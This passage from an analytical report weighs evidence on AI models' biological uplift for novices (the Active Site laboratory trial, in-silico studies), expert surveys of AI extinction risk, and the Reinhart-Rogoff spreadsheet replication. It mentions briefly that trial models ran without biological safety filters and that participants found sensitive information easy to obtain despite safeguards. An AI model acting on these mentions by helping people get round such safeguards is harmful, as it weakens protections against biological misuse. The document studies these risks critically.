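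Deloitte graded the plans and saw the participants' work, and Anthropic shared its complete assessment with outside testing partners. The public got averages, unexplained margins and a chart. Anthropic has run similar trials on several models, but no outside group appears to have repeated this one. The trials also drew on a small pool of graders. Two of RAND's eight experts came from Gryphon Scientific, which wrote and graded OpenAI's tasks, and Deloitte bought Gryphon's business in 2024. If those specialists share a mistaken idea of what makes a plan dangerous, agreement between the trials would not reveal it.

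Few other companies had run a comparable trial. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of an index of seven AI companies, lists such a trial only for Anthropic. It lists none for OpenAI, presumably because it does not count the GPT-4 trial from the year before.

When Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Opus 4, it said it was still evaluating whether the model needed the protections and might remove them if not. According to the news site WDBO, the company has since said Opus 4 was well below the level at which it could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. The 2025 decision was about help for novices, so that statement does not settle whether Opus 4 needed the stricter safeguards.

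## Laboratory trials and benchmarks of biological uplift since 2025

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions about troubleshooting laboratory work in their own specialties. The evidence from the planning trials was disputed, but this result looked clear, and it weakened an argument that AI companies had relied on. As METR points out, a company could previously use a model's below-expert scores to help rule out danger. Once models beat the experts on most biology tests, companies and governments needed to know whether a novice with such a model could do the laboratory work.

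A model could outscore nearly all the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test and still get many questions wrong. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts averaged 22%. Each question offers several statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies all the true ones, so someone who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time would get a six-statement question right only 26% of the time.

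### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest laboratory trial of this question in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. They all took a four-hour course in using AI before a statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models ran without the automatic filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

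Participants then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no technical instructions. The five tasks represented parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-risk materials. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that cannot replicate by itself.

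OpenAI's 2024 trial left room for argument about which result mattered most. Active Site publicly named one main outcome before its trial began, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. After the trial, the team lowered the success threshold for virus production fivefold because the materials it had supplied made the original target unrealistic. It also replaced the planned statistical test with one better suited to small counts. It made both changes before learning who was in which group, so it could not have chosen them to favour one side.

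The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. The funders had no authority over how the team designed or ran the trial.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A one-sided test for a benefit from AI gave a P-value of 0.759.

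### What nine successes can show

So few people succeeded that one more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal, and two more would have put the AI group ahead.

The team had expected many more people to finish, about 14 (19%) in the internet group and 31 (40%) in the AI group. Outside forecasters had also expected AI to help. With only five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed at least 13, about 2.6 times the internet group's rate, for a statistically significant result.

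Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Doubling the odds would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and tripling them would raise it to about 17%. Both chances of detection look too high, since a rough recalculation with the exact test that the trial used gives about 25% and 60%.

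The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The trial is more informative about the difference in percentage points, where the interval runs from 10 points worse with AI to 7 points better. If the AI group is treated as a sample of similar novices, probably no more than about 13% of such novices would finish under the same conditions. This is good evidence that mid-2025 models could not turn most beginners into competent virologists in two months.

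The same people tended to succeed at several tasks. If success at each core task had been independent of the others, only one or two people in each group would have completed all three. Success overlapped partly because participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could attempt virus production. Ability probably mattered too, since people who scored higher on a reasoning test were more likely to succeed at growing cells. The main result could therefore depend on which group happened to get a few unusually able people.

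### Signs of help on single tasks

More people succeeded at the individual tasks, so those results are less fragile. The table gives the success rates and the same one-sided P-values.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Ratio (95% interval) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.33 |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.06 |
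| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.75 |
| Producing a virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.19 |
| Measuring RNA (extra task) | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.29 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.76 |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and the evidence is strongest for growing cells. People with AI finished that task about six days earlier. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference in success was significant (80% against 63%, P = 0.025). But that analysis leaves out everyone who dropped out, and the team did not correct for testing several tasks. Correcting for five tests would have required a P-value below 0.01.

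Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and found that at 21 of them, more people in the AI group than in the comparison group had reached that step. Active Site's own summary reports 16 out of 17 steps, and 17 matches the number of steps in the core tasks alone. Both counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because anyone who reaches the fourth step has already passed the first three, so a small early lead can carry through a whole task.

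The team also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, allowing for differences in task difficulty and people's ability. It estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helps at all is 86%. The interval's upper bound happens to match that of the main result, which was calculated differently. Because the team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, it is weaker evidence than a preregistered result.

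Policymakers could easily misuse the bound of 2.6, because it applies to a single task and gains can compound over a project. If AI made each of three independent tasks 1.42 times as likely to succeed, it would make success at all three 2.9 times as likely. The trial does not show compounding on that scale, as the same statistical model puts the gain for the core tasks at 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. But a real project has many more steps, and participants in this trial never had to find materials, set up a laboratory or use the product of one task in the next.

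### Better answers on a computer

AI helped novices much more on computer-based biology tasks. Zhang and colleagues, at the AI company Scale AI, the biosecurity group SecureBio and two universities, tested 57 novices on eight sets of tasks. Those with AI did better on seven sets. They scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 5% for novices with only the internet and 22% for experts.

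The paper's summary reports that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a 3.4-fold increase. The interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, corresponds to accuracy with AI of between about 12% and 27%. The gain is still large and well beyond what chance would explain.

Only a few people produced much of this evidence. Ten participants with backgrounds such as English and philosophy answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and usually did one longer computing task each. Asking those ten people more questions makes the estimates of their performance more precise, but doesn't make them more representative. The comparison with experts is also uneven, because experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the study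 aimed to give novices ample time.

According to the study's summary, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The detailed results show only that these participants gave no indication of difficulty in their written comments, which is not the same as reporting little difficulty. The percentage matches 69 out of 77, but the study had only 57 participants, so the analysis may have counted some people more than once.

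The kind of task probably explains why Zhang's study and the Active Site trial got different results. Better models cannot explain it, because both used many of the same models in the same year. Novices can copy a model's answer to a written question, and they would often have scored higher if they had copied more. On one molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49%, while novices using them scored 25%. In the laboratory, participants had to carry out the answer physically, notice when something had gone wrong and describe the problem to the model. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture.

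AI did not help novices on one set of computer tasks, the only such set. The researchers gave all the novices the scientific paper it was based on, and those without AI scored 58%, against 53% for those with it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI mainly helps novices find the right source, which nobody needed to do here. This explanation is tentative because the researchers also left out part of the instructions by mistake, and some models refused to answer.

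### What the other trials add

A tiny earlier laboratory pilot pointed towards uplift. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory attempted a routine three-day experiment. Three of the five with ChatGPT o1 succeeded on the first attempt, against one of the five with only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur about 26% of the time.

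The paper states that three people in the internet group had succeeded after two attempts, but it describes only two successes, one on the first attempt and one on the second. The AI group had four successes by then, so the final gap was one or two people. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which probably made the groups more alike.

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that trials of this kind should concentrate on describing how people use AI, because people and circumstances vary too much for formal tests. The larger trial suggests that researchers can do both, since Active Site ran a formal test and also kept conversations, notebooks and search records that other researchers could examine later. The pilot's advice to pick a task that very few people can do without AI is sound, but if the task is also too hard with AI, as the core tasks were for most people in 2025, a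 trial produces few successes in either group.

In mid-2026, a literature review posted on an internet forum collected 11 trials that compared people with and without AI. Most of the written and computer-based trials pointed towards some benefit, but only two of these had statistically significant results, Zhang's and a recent Anthropic trial with trained biologists. The review found only two laboratory trials, by Active Site and Los Alamos, and neither had a significant result. It left out the eight-person laboratory pilot in which Anthropic saw no sign of uplift.

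The trials differ on who benefits most. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, experts gained more than students, though the experts also had a less restricted model. In a small trial described in the review, biologists working on an unfamiliar topic did slightly worse with AI because it misled them. The trials used different models, tasks and scoring, so their results cannot simply be averaged.

The review says that no group completed all the core tasks in the Active Site trial, when nine people did, and it swaps the results for the two models in RAND's trial. It also concludes that any uplift for novices in the laboratory is too small to be dangerous. The trials can't support that conclusion, because one was too small to detect much, the other had few successes, and neither measured how much uplift would be dangerous.

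### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

Many people read the Active Site result as confirmation that tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing, is a strong barrier to misuse. If they are right, better models would help novices only a little, because the difficulty is in the manual and visual skill the work requires.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and their colleagues at SecureBio and RAND challenged this reading in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, which reanalyzes trial records from the AI group's DNA assembly task. Participants first chose their materials, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original paper counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, but only 12 of them (21%) succeeded at the task, which made manual skill look like the main obstacle.

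The notebooks, however, showed that many of the 56 had requested several options, including wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, only 29 people by this count used both materials and a method that could have worked. If the 12 successes came from those 29, the success rate for the manual part was 41%. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given incorrect advice.

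This correction is useful but has limits. Rodriguez and colleagues classified people by their last attempt, so someone who started with the right materials, failed because of poor technique and then switched to the wrong ones would count as having chosen badly. Their published counts also cover only the AI group. People without AI succeeded at this task slightly more often, so comparing the two groups' choices would help show whether the models' advice did harm or just failed to help. The reanalysis is also not fully independent, since SecureBio staff had helped with the original trial.

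SecureBio's *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest path to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak safeguard. The trial gives this some support, because 55% of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, a task that many would expect to require a teacher. Hong and colleagues call that rate much higher than anticipated, although their plan had assumed 53%. The other two core tasks support the opposite view. Only 18% of the same group succeeded at assembling DNA and 12% at producing a virus, compared with the 59% and 42% that the plan had assumed.

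### Models that are already out of date

The trial tested the models available in summer 2025. Participants mostly used o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and had access to GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues published the results six months later, by which time the companies had released stronger models. Anyone who cites the trial as evidence about the models of late 2026 is extrapolating.

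Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models cope better with badly written questions and no longer make several of the consequential mistakes the researchers found. If better advice had led all 60 people in the AI group who requested materials to a workable approach, and 41% of them had then succeeded, roughly 25 would have completed the DNA assembly task instead of 12. That would have raised the AI group's rate from 16% to 32%, against 18% without AI. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly in 2025 may also have been better at the manual work. Only a new trial could test the estimate, and nobody appears to have published a comparable one with 2026 models.

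Meanwhile, benchmarks are moving closer to laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which models interpret raw experimental data. Older tests often use clean charts chosen for scientific papers, whereas real laboratory work produces failed experiments and unclear images. The new tasks address one likely reason why benchmark scores overstated how much models helped novices. However, they test only the model, so they cannot show whether a beginner would know what to photograph or ask.

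Automation could also reduce the need for manual skill. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Turner (2026) describes a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn written requests into experiments and run the equipment. People built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some equipment failures. Turner notes that the work behind the laboratory did not measure how much such a system would help a novice. But if laboratories like this become common, trials in which people do everything by hand will be less useful for estimating the real danger.

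### Novices or experts

Some critics think the Active Site trial tested the wrong people. Experts know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer, so they would probably benefit from a better model before novices do. Past attackers have often had scientific training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in science, and a senior biodefence researcher probably carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. Companies could respond late if they wait for novices to succeed before tightening safeguards.

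The main argument for studying novices is that they far outnumber experts. One forum commenter illustrates this with a deliberately simple calculation. If one person in a million would attempt mass murder given the means, there would be 300 such people among the 300 million in the United States, but on average only 0.2 among the country's roughly 200,000 biology PhDs.

The relevant measure, though, is how much AI adds to each person's chance of success. For illustration, if AI doubles a novice's chance from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000 and raises an expert's from 10% to 15%, the expected number of extra successful attacks is 0.003 among the 300 novices and 0.01 among the 0.2 experts. The experts add more expected attacks, even though AI raises their chance by a smaller proportion. If AI instead raised a novice's chance to 1 in 1,000, the novices would add about 0.3, far more than the experts.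 The dispute therefore depends on a novice's absolute chance of completing a whole project, which no trial has measured.

"Novice" also covers a wide range of people. In the Active Site trial, 81% were undergraduates and half studied biological sciences. Those who took a reasoning test averaged about 115, where the population average is 100. Such participants are more capable than a typical member of the public, so their low completion rate is somewhat more reassuring than the same rate in a random sample. But they did not have the partial expertise that worries critics most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review, suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

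The evidence on experts so far comes from written work. According to the forum review, Anthropic's 2026 trial found that biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 without it when planning a catastrophic biological scenario, a significant difference. Even the best plans were not fully workable. The ratio between the two scores, 1.7, is not easily compared with the ratio of 2.53 for novices using Claude Opus 4, because the tasks differed and the experts had a higher starting score.

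The review found no laboratory trial with experienced participants. METR's article, by one of the Active Site trial's authors, explains why one would be difficult to run. Expert teams are harder to recruit than students, and success in original research is harder to define than success at an established procedure. Experts also differ greatly, so researchers would have to recruit many of them or compare each expert's work with and without AI.

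## Expert surveys and forecasts of catastrophic risk

No trial can measure the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, so policymakers have only people's judgement to go on, which researchers collect through surveys. A good survey can show how many AI researchers put the risk above some level and whether that share is growing, but not whether they are right, because there is no record of past extinctions to compare their answers with.

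In the best-known survey, 1,321 researchers gave an average probability of 16.2% that AI will cause human extinction or something similar. The 95% confidence interval, roughly 15% to 17%, shows how precisely the survey estimated average opinion, which is easy to mistake for precision about the risk itself. The same answers would produce the same interval even if every researcher were guessing.

### The AI Impacts survey

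AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the October 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They emailed everyone they could reach who had published at any of six leading AI venues the year before, and offered $50 for taking part. They got 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, a rate of 15%.

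Nearly all respondents estimated how good or bad the long-run effects would be if AI came to outperform people at every task. Each also received one of three more direct questions about extinction, chosen at random. The shares in the last column come from the 2025 journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

| Outcome in the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
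| "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", if AI outperforms people at everything | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. If five people answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 70%, their median would be 5% and their mean about 19%. The real answers were about as spread out, so neither the median nor the mean describes a view that most researchers share. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reused the public data and found that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers ran from 0% to 70%.

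### How the wording changes the answer

The last row of the table is illogical. Extinction through losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together, yet its median estimate is twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, but chance alone would produce a gap this large between the means less than 1% of the time. Naming a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

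The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% also exaggerates the change, since the share of respondents who answered at least 10% rose only from 47% to 51%. People answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them choose 10% or more. If about four more in every hundred respondents to the general extinction question had answered 10% or more, its well-known median would be 10% instead of 5%.

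Answers about timing are even more sensitive to wording. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they gave the same chance for every *occupation* only by 2116. Adamczewski (2024) writes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that such dates also depend on how the analyst fits a curve to each person's answers and combines the curves.

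The largest wording effect comes from a different study, by Karger and colleagues, in which college graduates gave an extinction risk nearly a million times lower when the question listed the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts replies in its methods *FAQ* that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that somebody who means 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. That is a fair defence of the median, but AI Impacts did not try the "1 in X" format on AI researchers, so nobody knows how much their answers would change.

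### Who answered, and what they meant

People who worry about AI may be more willing to answer questions about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much the choice of respondents can matter. An audience that had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject gave a median of around 50% on an adapted version of the extinction question.

AI Impacts left risk out of its invitation to limit selection bias, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. About 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and about 10% had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Even if everyone in that 10% answered 5% or more, removing them would leave 53% of the rest at 5% or more, so the median would still be at least 5%. The 85% who never replied could still differ from respondents in ways that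 nobody measured.

I would worry more about what the answers mean.

The direct questions cover both extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and AI Impacts accepts that it can't separate the two. It sees some evidence that extinction alone accounts for only a small part of the probability respondents gave. "Researchers see a 5% chance of extinction" is therefore a misquotation and probably an overstatement.

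### How people quote the figure

The survey is also getting old. AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024 and described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. Traders on Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), a prediction market, were still waiting for them in March 2026. The median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but between 2022 and 2023 the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

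AI researchers' opinions may have shifted since 2023, when 35% of AI Impacts' respondents preferred slower progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Because survey answers depend so much on wording, the two figures are not enough to establish a trend.

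Campaigners use the 2023 figures to show that experts are worried. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, correctly reports that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform people at everything. But it offers this as evidence of a "broad consensus" that misaligned AI is a significant threat, when 62% gave less than a 10% chance and about 42% gave less than 5%. The finding that 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority would have suited the proposal's purpose better.

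Small misquotations are common. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that roughly 40% of respondents gave *more than* 10%, but the survey counted those who gave *at least* 10%. The difference matters because so many people answered exactly 10%. Grace and colleagues make the same mistake in their own text when they write that up to 51% gave "greater than 10%". If that were true, the median for that question would have been above 10%.

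Personal estimates get more attention than surveys. *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, September 2026) reported one employee's estimate for the next decade. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objected that such percentages sound scientific but have no data behind them. Shendruk is right about the lack of data, but changes the researcher's "within the next decade" to "by 2030".

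Chatbots now repeat these numbers too. Kauk put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models and got a median answer of 10%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. Surveys, experts or forecasters were mentioned in 18% of the models' explanations. Kauk concludes that the answers probably echo what people have published, so a policymaker who asks a chatbot may wrongly conclude that researchers agree.

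Organisations can misreport their own surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that its average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), a forum post, pointed out that the institute had actually asked experts what percentage of the panel would eventually choose "rapid" as the best description. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would have answered 25%.

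### The epidemic forecasts

The same institute ran the main study of expert opinion on AI and biological risk. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on other subjects. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% a year if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher one.

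The 1.5% is the risk experts estimated when asked to imagine that AI had succeeded on the test in early 2026. It does not isolate the effect of that success. Most of the experts did not expect AI to do so well until after 2030, so success that early would mean AI was improving unexpectedly fast, and probably in other dangerous ways as well. A company that made its model fail the test would therefore not necessarily bring the risk back down to 0.3%.

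Another result suggests that the experts did not distinguish finely between conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a median risk estimate of 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus. That would be far more alarming than a high score on a written test, yet the experts gave it a slightly lower risk. With 46 people, the difference could easily be noise, but one would expect the risk to be much higher in the influenza case. The experts thought that safeguards against jailbreaking, together with mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, would lower the 1.25% to 0.4%.

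The condition was met almost at once. OpenAI's o3 had matched the top virologists by April 2025, so on a literal reading the yearly risk was now 1.5%. But when the institute surveyed a new group later that year, the median for 2028 was 0.3% again, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The change of respondents may explain some of the difference, but the result is still a good reason not to treat "the risk rises fivefold when a model passes this test" as a rule.

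Answers in the new group also varied widely. A quarter of its members put the yearly risk at 0.005% or less (at most one such outbreak every 20,000 years), and a quarter put it at 1% or more (at least one a century). The middle half of the answers therefore spanned a 200-fold range, and a fivefold increase is small by comparison.

### A direct test of the forecasters

The new group had been recruited to predict the results of the Active Site trial, in which novices attempted laboratory work with and without AI. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the predictions with the share of novices who completed all three core tasks.

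| Median forecast | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 30 biosecurity experts | Between 8% and 30% | Between 16% and 40% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Every group of forecasters expected AI to help, and all of them overestimated how many novices would succeed. Because so few novices succeeded, the true success rate for the internet group could be from about 2% to 15%, so the superforecasters' forecast of 8% and the overall median of 12% could both be consistent with the result. But the upper limit for the AI group is about 13%, and all the forecasts for that group were too high.

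The superforecasters came closest, but mainly because they judged the difficulty of the tasks better. On the effect of AI, which is what matters for policy, they did no better than the virologists. Their medians imply that AI would add 8 percentage points and double the success rate, while the virologists' medians imply that it would add 10 points and raise the rate by only a third. None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. Parry and colleagues call the ranking robust because it held in more than 75% of random resamples of the forecasters, but it may have failed in nearly a quarter of them.

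Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the results and gave new estimates of the outbreak risk. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change is reasonable, because a trial of 2025 models is only weak evidence about outbreaks in 2028. The forecasters said they would be more worried if a repeat in 2026 found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, in which case their median would rise to 0.7%.

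Their answers about these hypothetical trials were also much closer together than before. Parry and colleagues see this as growing consensus, but the forecasters had seen each other's estimates as well as the results, so they may have moved closer together without becoming more accurate.

### From short-run accuracy to rare catastrophes

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Checking this requires many questions with known answers, and one trial provides only a few closely related ones. The institute scored the forecasters on 12 questions about the laboratory trial and picked out the 15 who did best, ten of them superforecasters and none of them virologists. Before the results came out, their median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.18%, against 0.3% for the whole group. Although these 15 did well on the laboratory questions, they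 still disagreed about outbreaks, with the middle half of their estimates ranging from 0.01% to 0.725%.

In a 2022 tournament that Grace and colleagues describe, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The superforecasters' record is a limited reason to prefer their estimate, because they earned it mostly on questions about ordinary political events that were settled fairly soon. In the epidemic study, they were as wrong as the experts about how quickly AI would match the virologists. Both groups underestimated AI in that study, whereas the forecasts for the Active Site trial overestimated it, so there is no simple correction to apply to the next forecast.

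Waiting for events would take too long to show which forecasts are right. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.3% and another at 1.5%. About 250 years would have to pass without an epidemic before the evidence favoured the lower figure by 20 to 1. A faster test would be to ask both about several hundred unrelated rare events whose outcomes will soon be known. If a forecaster gives each of 300 such events a 0.3% chance, about one should occur. If four or five do, that forecaster's small probabilities are probably too low, although even a good score would not show that the forecaster understands epidemics.

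How a survey defines catastrophe can matter as much as the forecasters' skill. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. A financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, and a single severe hurricane can cost that much, so these estimates are less alarming than they sound next to 0.3% a year.

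## How other fields check numbers that policy depends on

Many of the figures in AI policy are calculations that somebody else can redo, although a forecast of catastrophe may take centuries to check against events. Economists, transport officials and epidemiologists have all produced numbers that governments relied on and that later turned out to be wrong or came under attack. In each case, how well the numbers were checked depended heavily on what the checkers were allowed to see.

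### Reinhart and Rogoff's debt threshold

In 2010 the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published *Growth in a Time of Debt*, a short paper on 20 rich countries. They grouped each country's years from 1946 to 2009 by government debt relative to GDP, the country's annual output. They reported average growth of 2.8% to 4.1% a year when debt was below 90% of GDP, and −0.1% when it was above.

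Governments were then deciding how quickly to cut the deficits left by the financial crisis, and many politicians used the 90% figure. *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (Herndon, Ash and Pollin, 2013) reports that the figure was the only evidence on debt and growth in Republican congressman Paul Ryan's 2013 budget plan, which the House of Representatives passed. George Osborne, the British finance minister, often cited the work too. Reinhart and Rogoff had been more careful than some of their readers. They compared their number to a speed limit, as defenders of compute thresholds do, and did not claim that growth suddenly drops between 89% and 91%.

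Thomas Herndon found the problems in a course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, taught by Michael Ash and Robert Pollin, that required every doctoral student to replicate a published paper. He could not reproduce the averages from the data that Reinhart and Rogoff had put online. According to Pollin's *Response to Charges Concerning the Herndon/Ash/Pollin Replication* (2014), Herndon asked three times for the full documentation before Reinhart sent the working spreadsheet on 4 April 2013. Herndon, Ash and Pollin posted their reanalysis 11 days later, about three years after the original paper.

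A formula in the spreadsheet mistakenly averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of 30 to 49, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. The calculation also left out the first postwar years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, when all three had debts above 90% of GDP and were mostly growing. It included the same years for the United States, when its economy was mostly shrinking.

The remaining dispute was about weighting. Reinhart and Rogoff first averaged each country's growth over its high-debt years, then averaged those country figures. Only seven countries were left in the highest-debt category: Greece, Ireland, Italy, Japan, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States.

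(2.9 + 2.4 + 1.0 + 0.7 − 7.9 + 2.4 − 2.0) / 7 ≈ −0.1

New Zealand's figure of −7.9% comes from a single year, 1951, and was miscopied from −7.6%. The average gives it the same weight as the British figure, which covers 19 years. Without New Zealand, the other six countries average +1.2%.

Herndon and colleagues restored the missing data, gave every year equal weight, and found average growth of 2.2%. They also calculated the effect of each problem separately and in combination.

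| Problems present | Average growth with debt above 90% |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| Spreadsheet error only | 1.9% |
| Missing years only | 1.9% |
| Equal weight for each country only | 1.9% |
| Missing years and equal country weights | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |
| All three and the copying slip | −0.1% |

Each problem, including the famous spreadsheet error, lowers the average by only 0.3 points on its own. Most of the drop came from the missing years and the weighting combined. The missing years left New Zealand with one very bad year, and the weighting then gave that year as much influence as a whole country.

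### The authors' reply

Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet error on the night they received the critique. In their longer reply, *Reinhart and Rogoff* (2013), they denied that they had selectively excluded data or used an unconventional weighting. Rogoff later attributed most of the difference to the weighting. This is true if one corrects the weighting first, which raises the average from 0.0% to 1.7%. But restoring the missing years first raises it to 1.4%, so whichever correction comes first accounts for most of the difference.

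The weighting is also a matter of judgement. Giving every year equal weight can be criticised too, because growth in one year is related to growth in the next. Herndon and colleagues accept that 19 British years are therefore not 19 independent pieces of evidence. The more serious problem is that reasonable alternatives changed the result by about two percentage points, and a reader of the 2010 paper could not have known that.

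Reinhart and Rogoff also replied that in public they had always used medians, which showed growth about one point lower above the threshold. The medians contained the same errors. *Errata* (Reinhart and Rogoff, 2013), their formal correction of 5 May, raised median growth above the 90% threshold from 1.6% to either 2.5% or 1.9%, depending on which historical record of New Zealand's growth they used. Median growth just below the threshold is 2.9%, so the drop is either 0.4 or 1.0 points. Herndon and colleagues quote only the 0.4-point drop. The 1.0-point drop matches the original public claim, though it again depends on a few years in New Zealand.

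None of these corrections shows whether debt slows growth or slow growth raises debt. Herndon and colleagues were checking the calculation, so they kept the original paper's assumption that debt was the cause.

### The West Coast rail franchise

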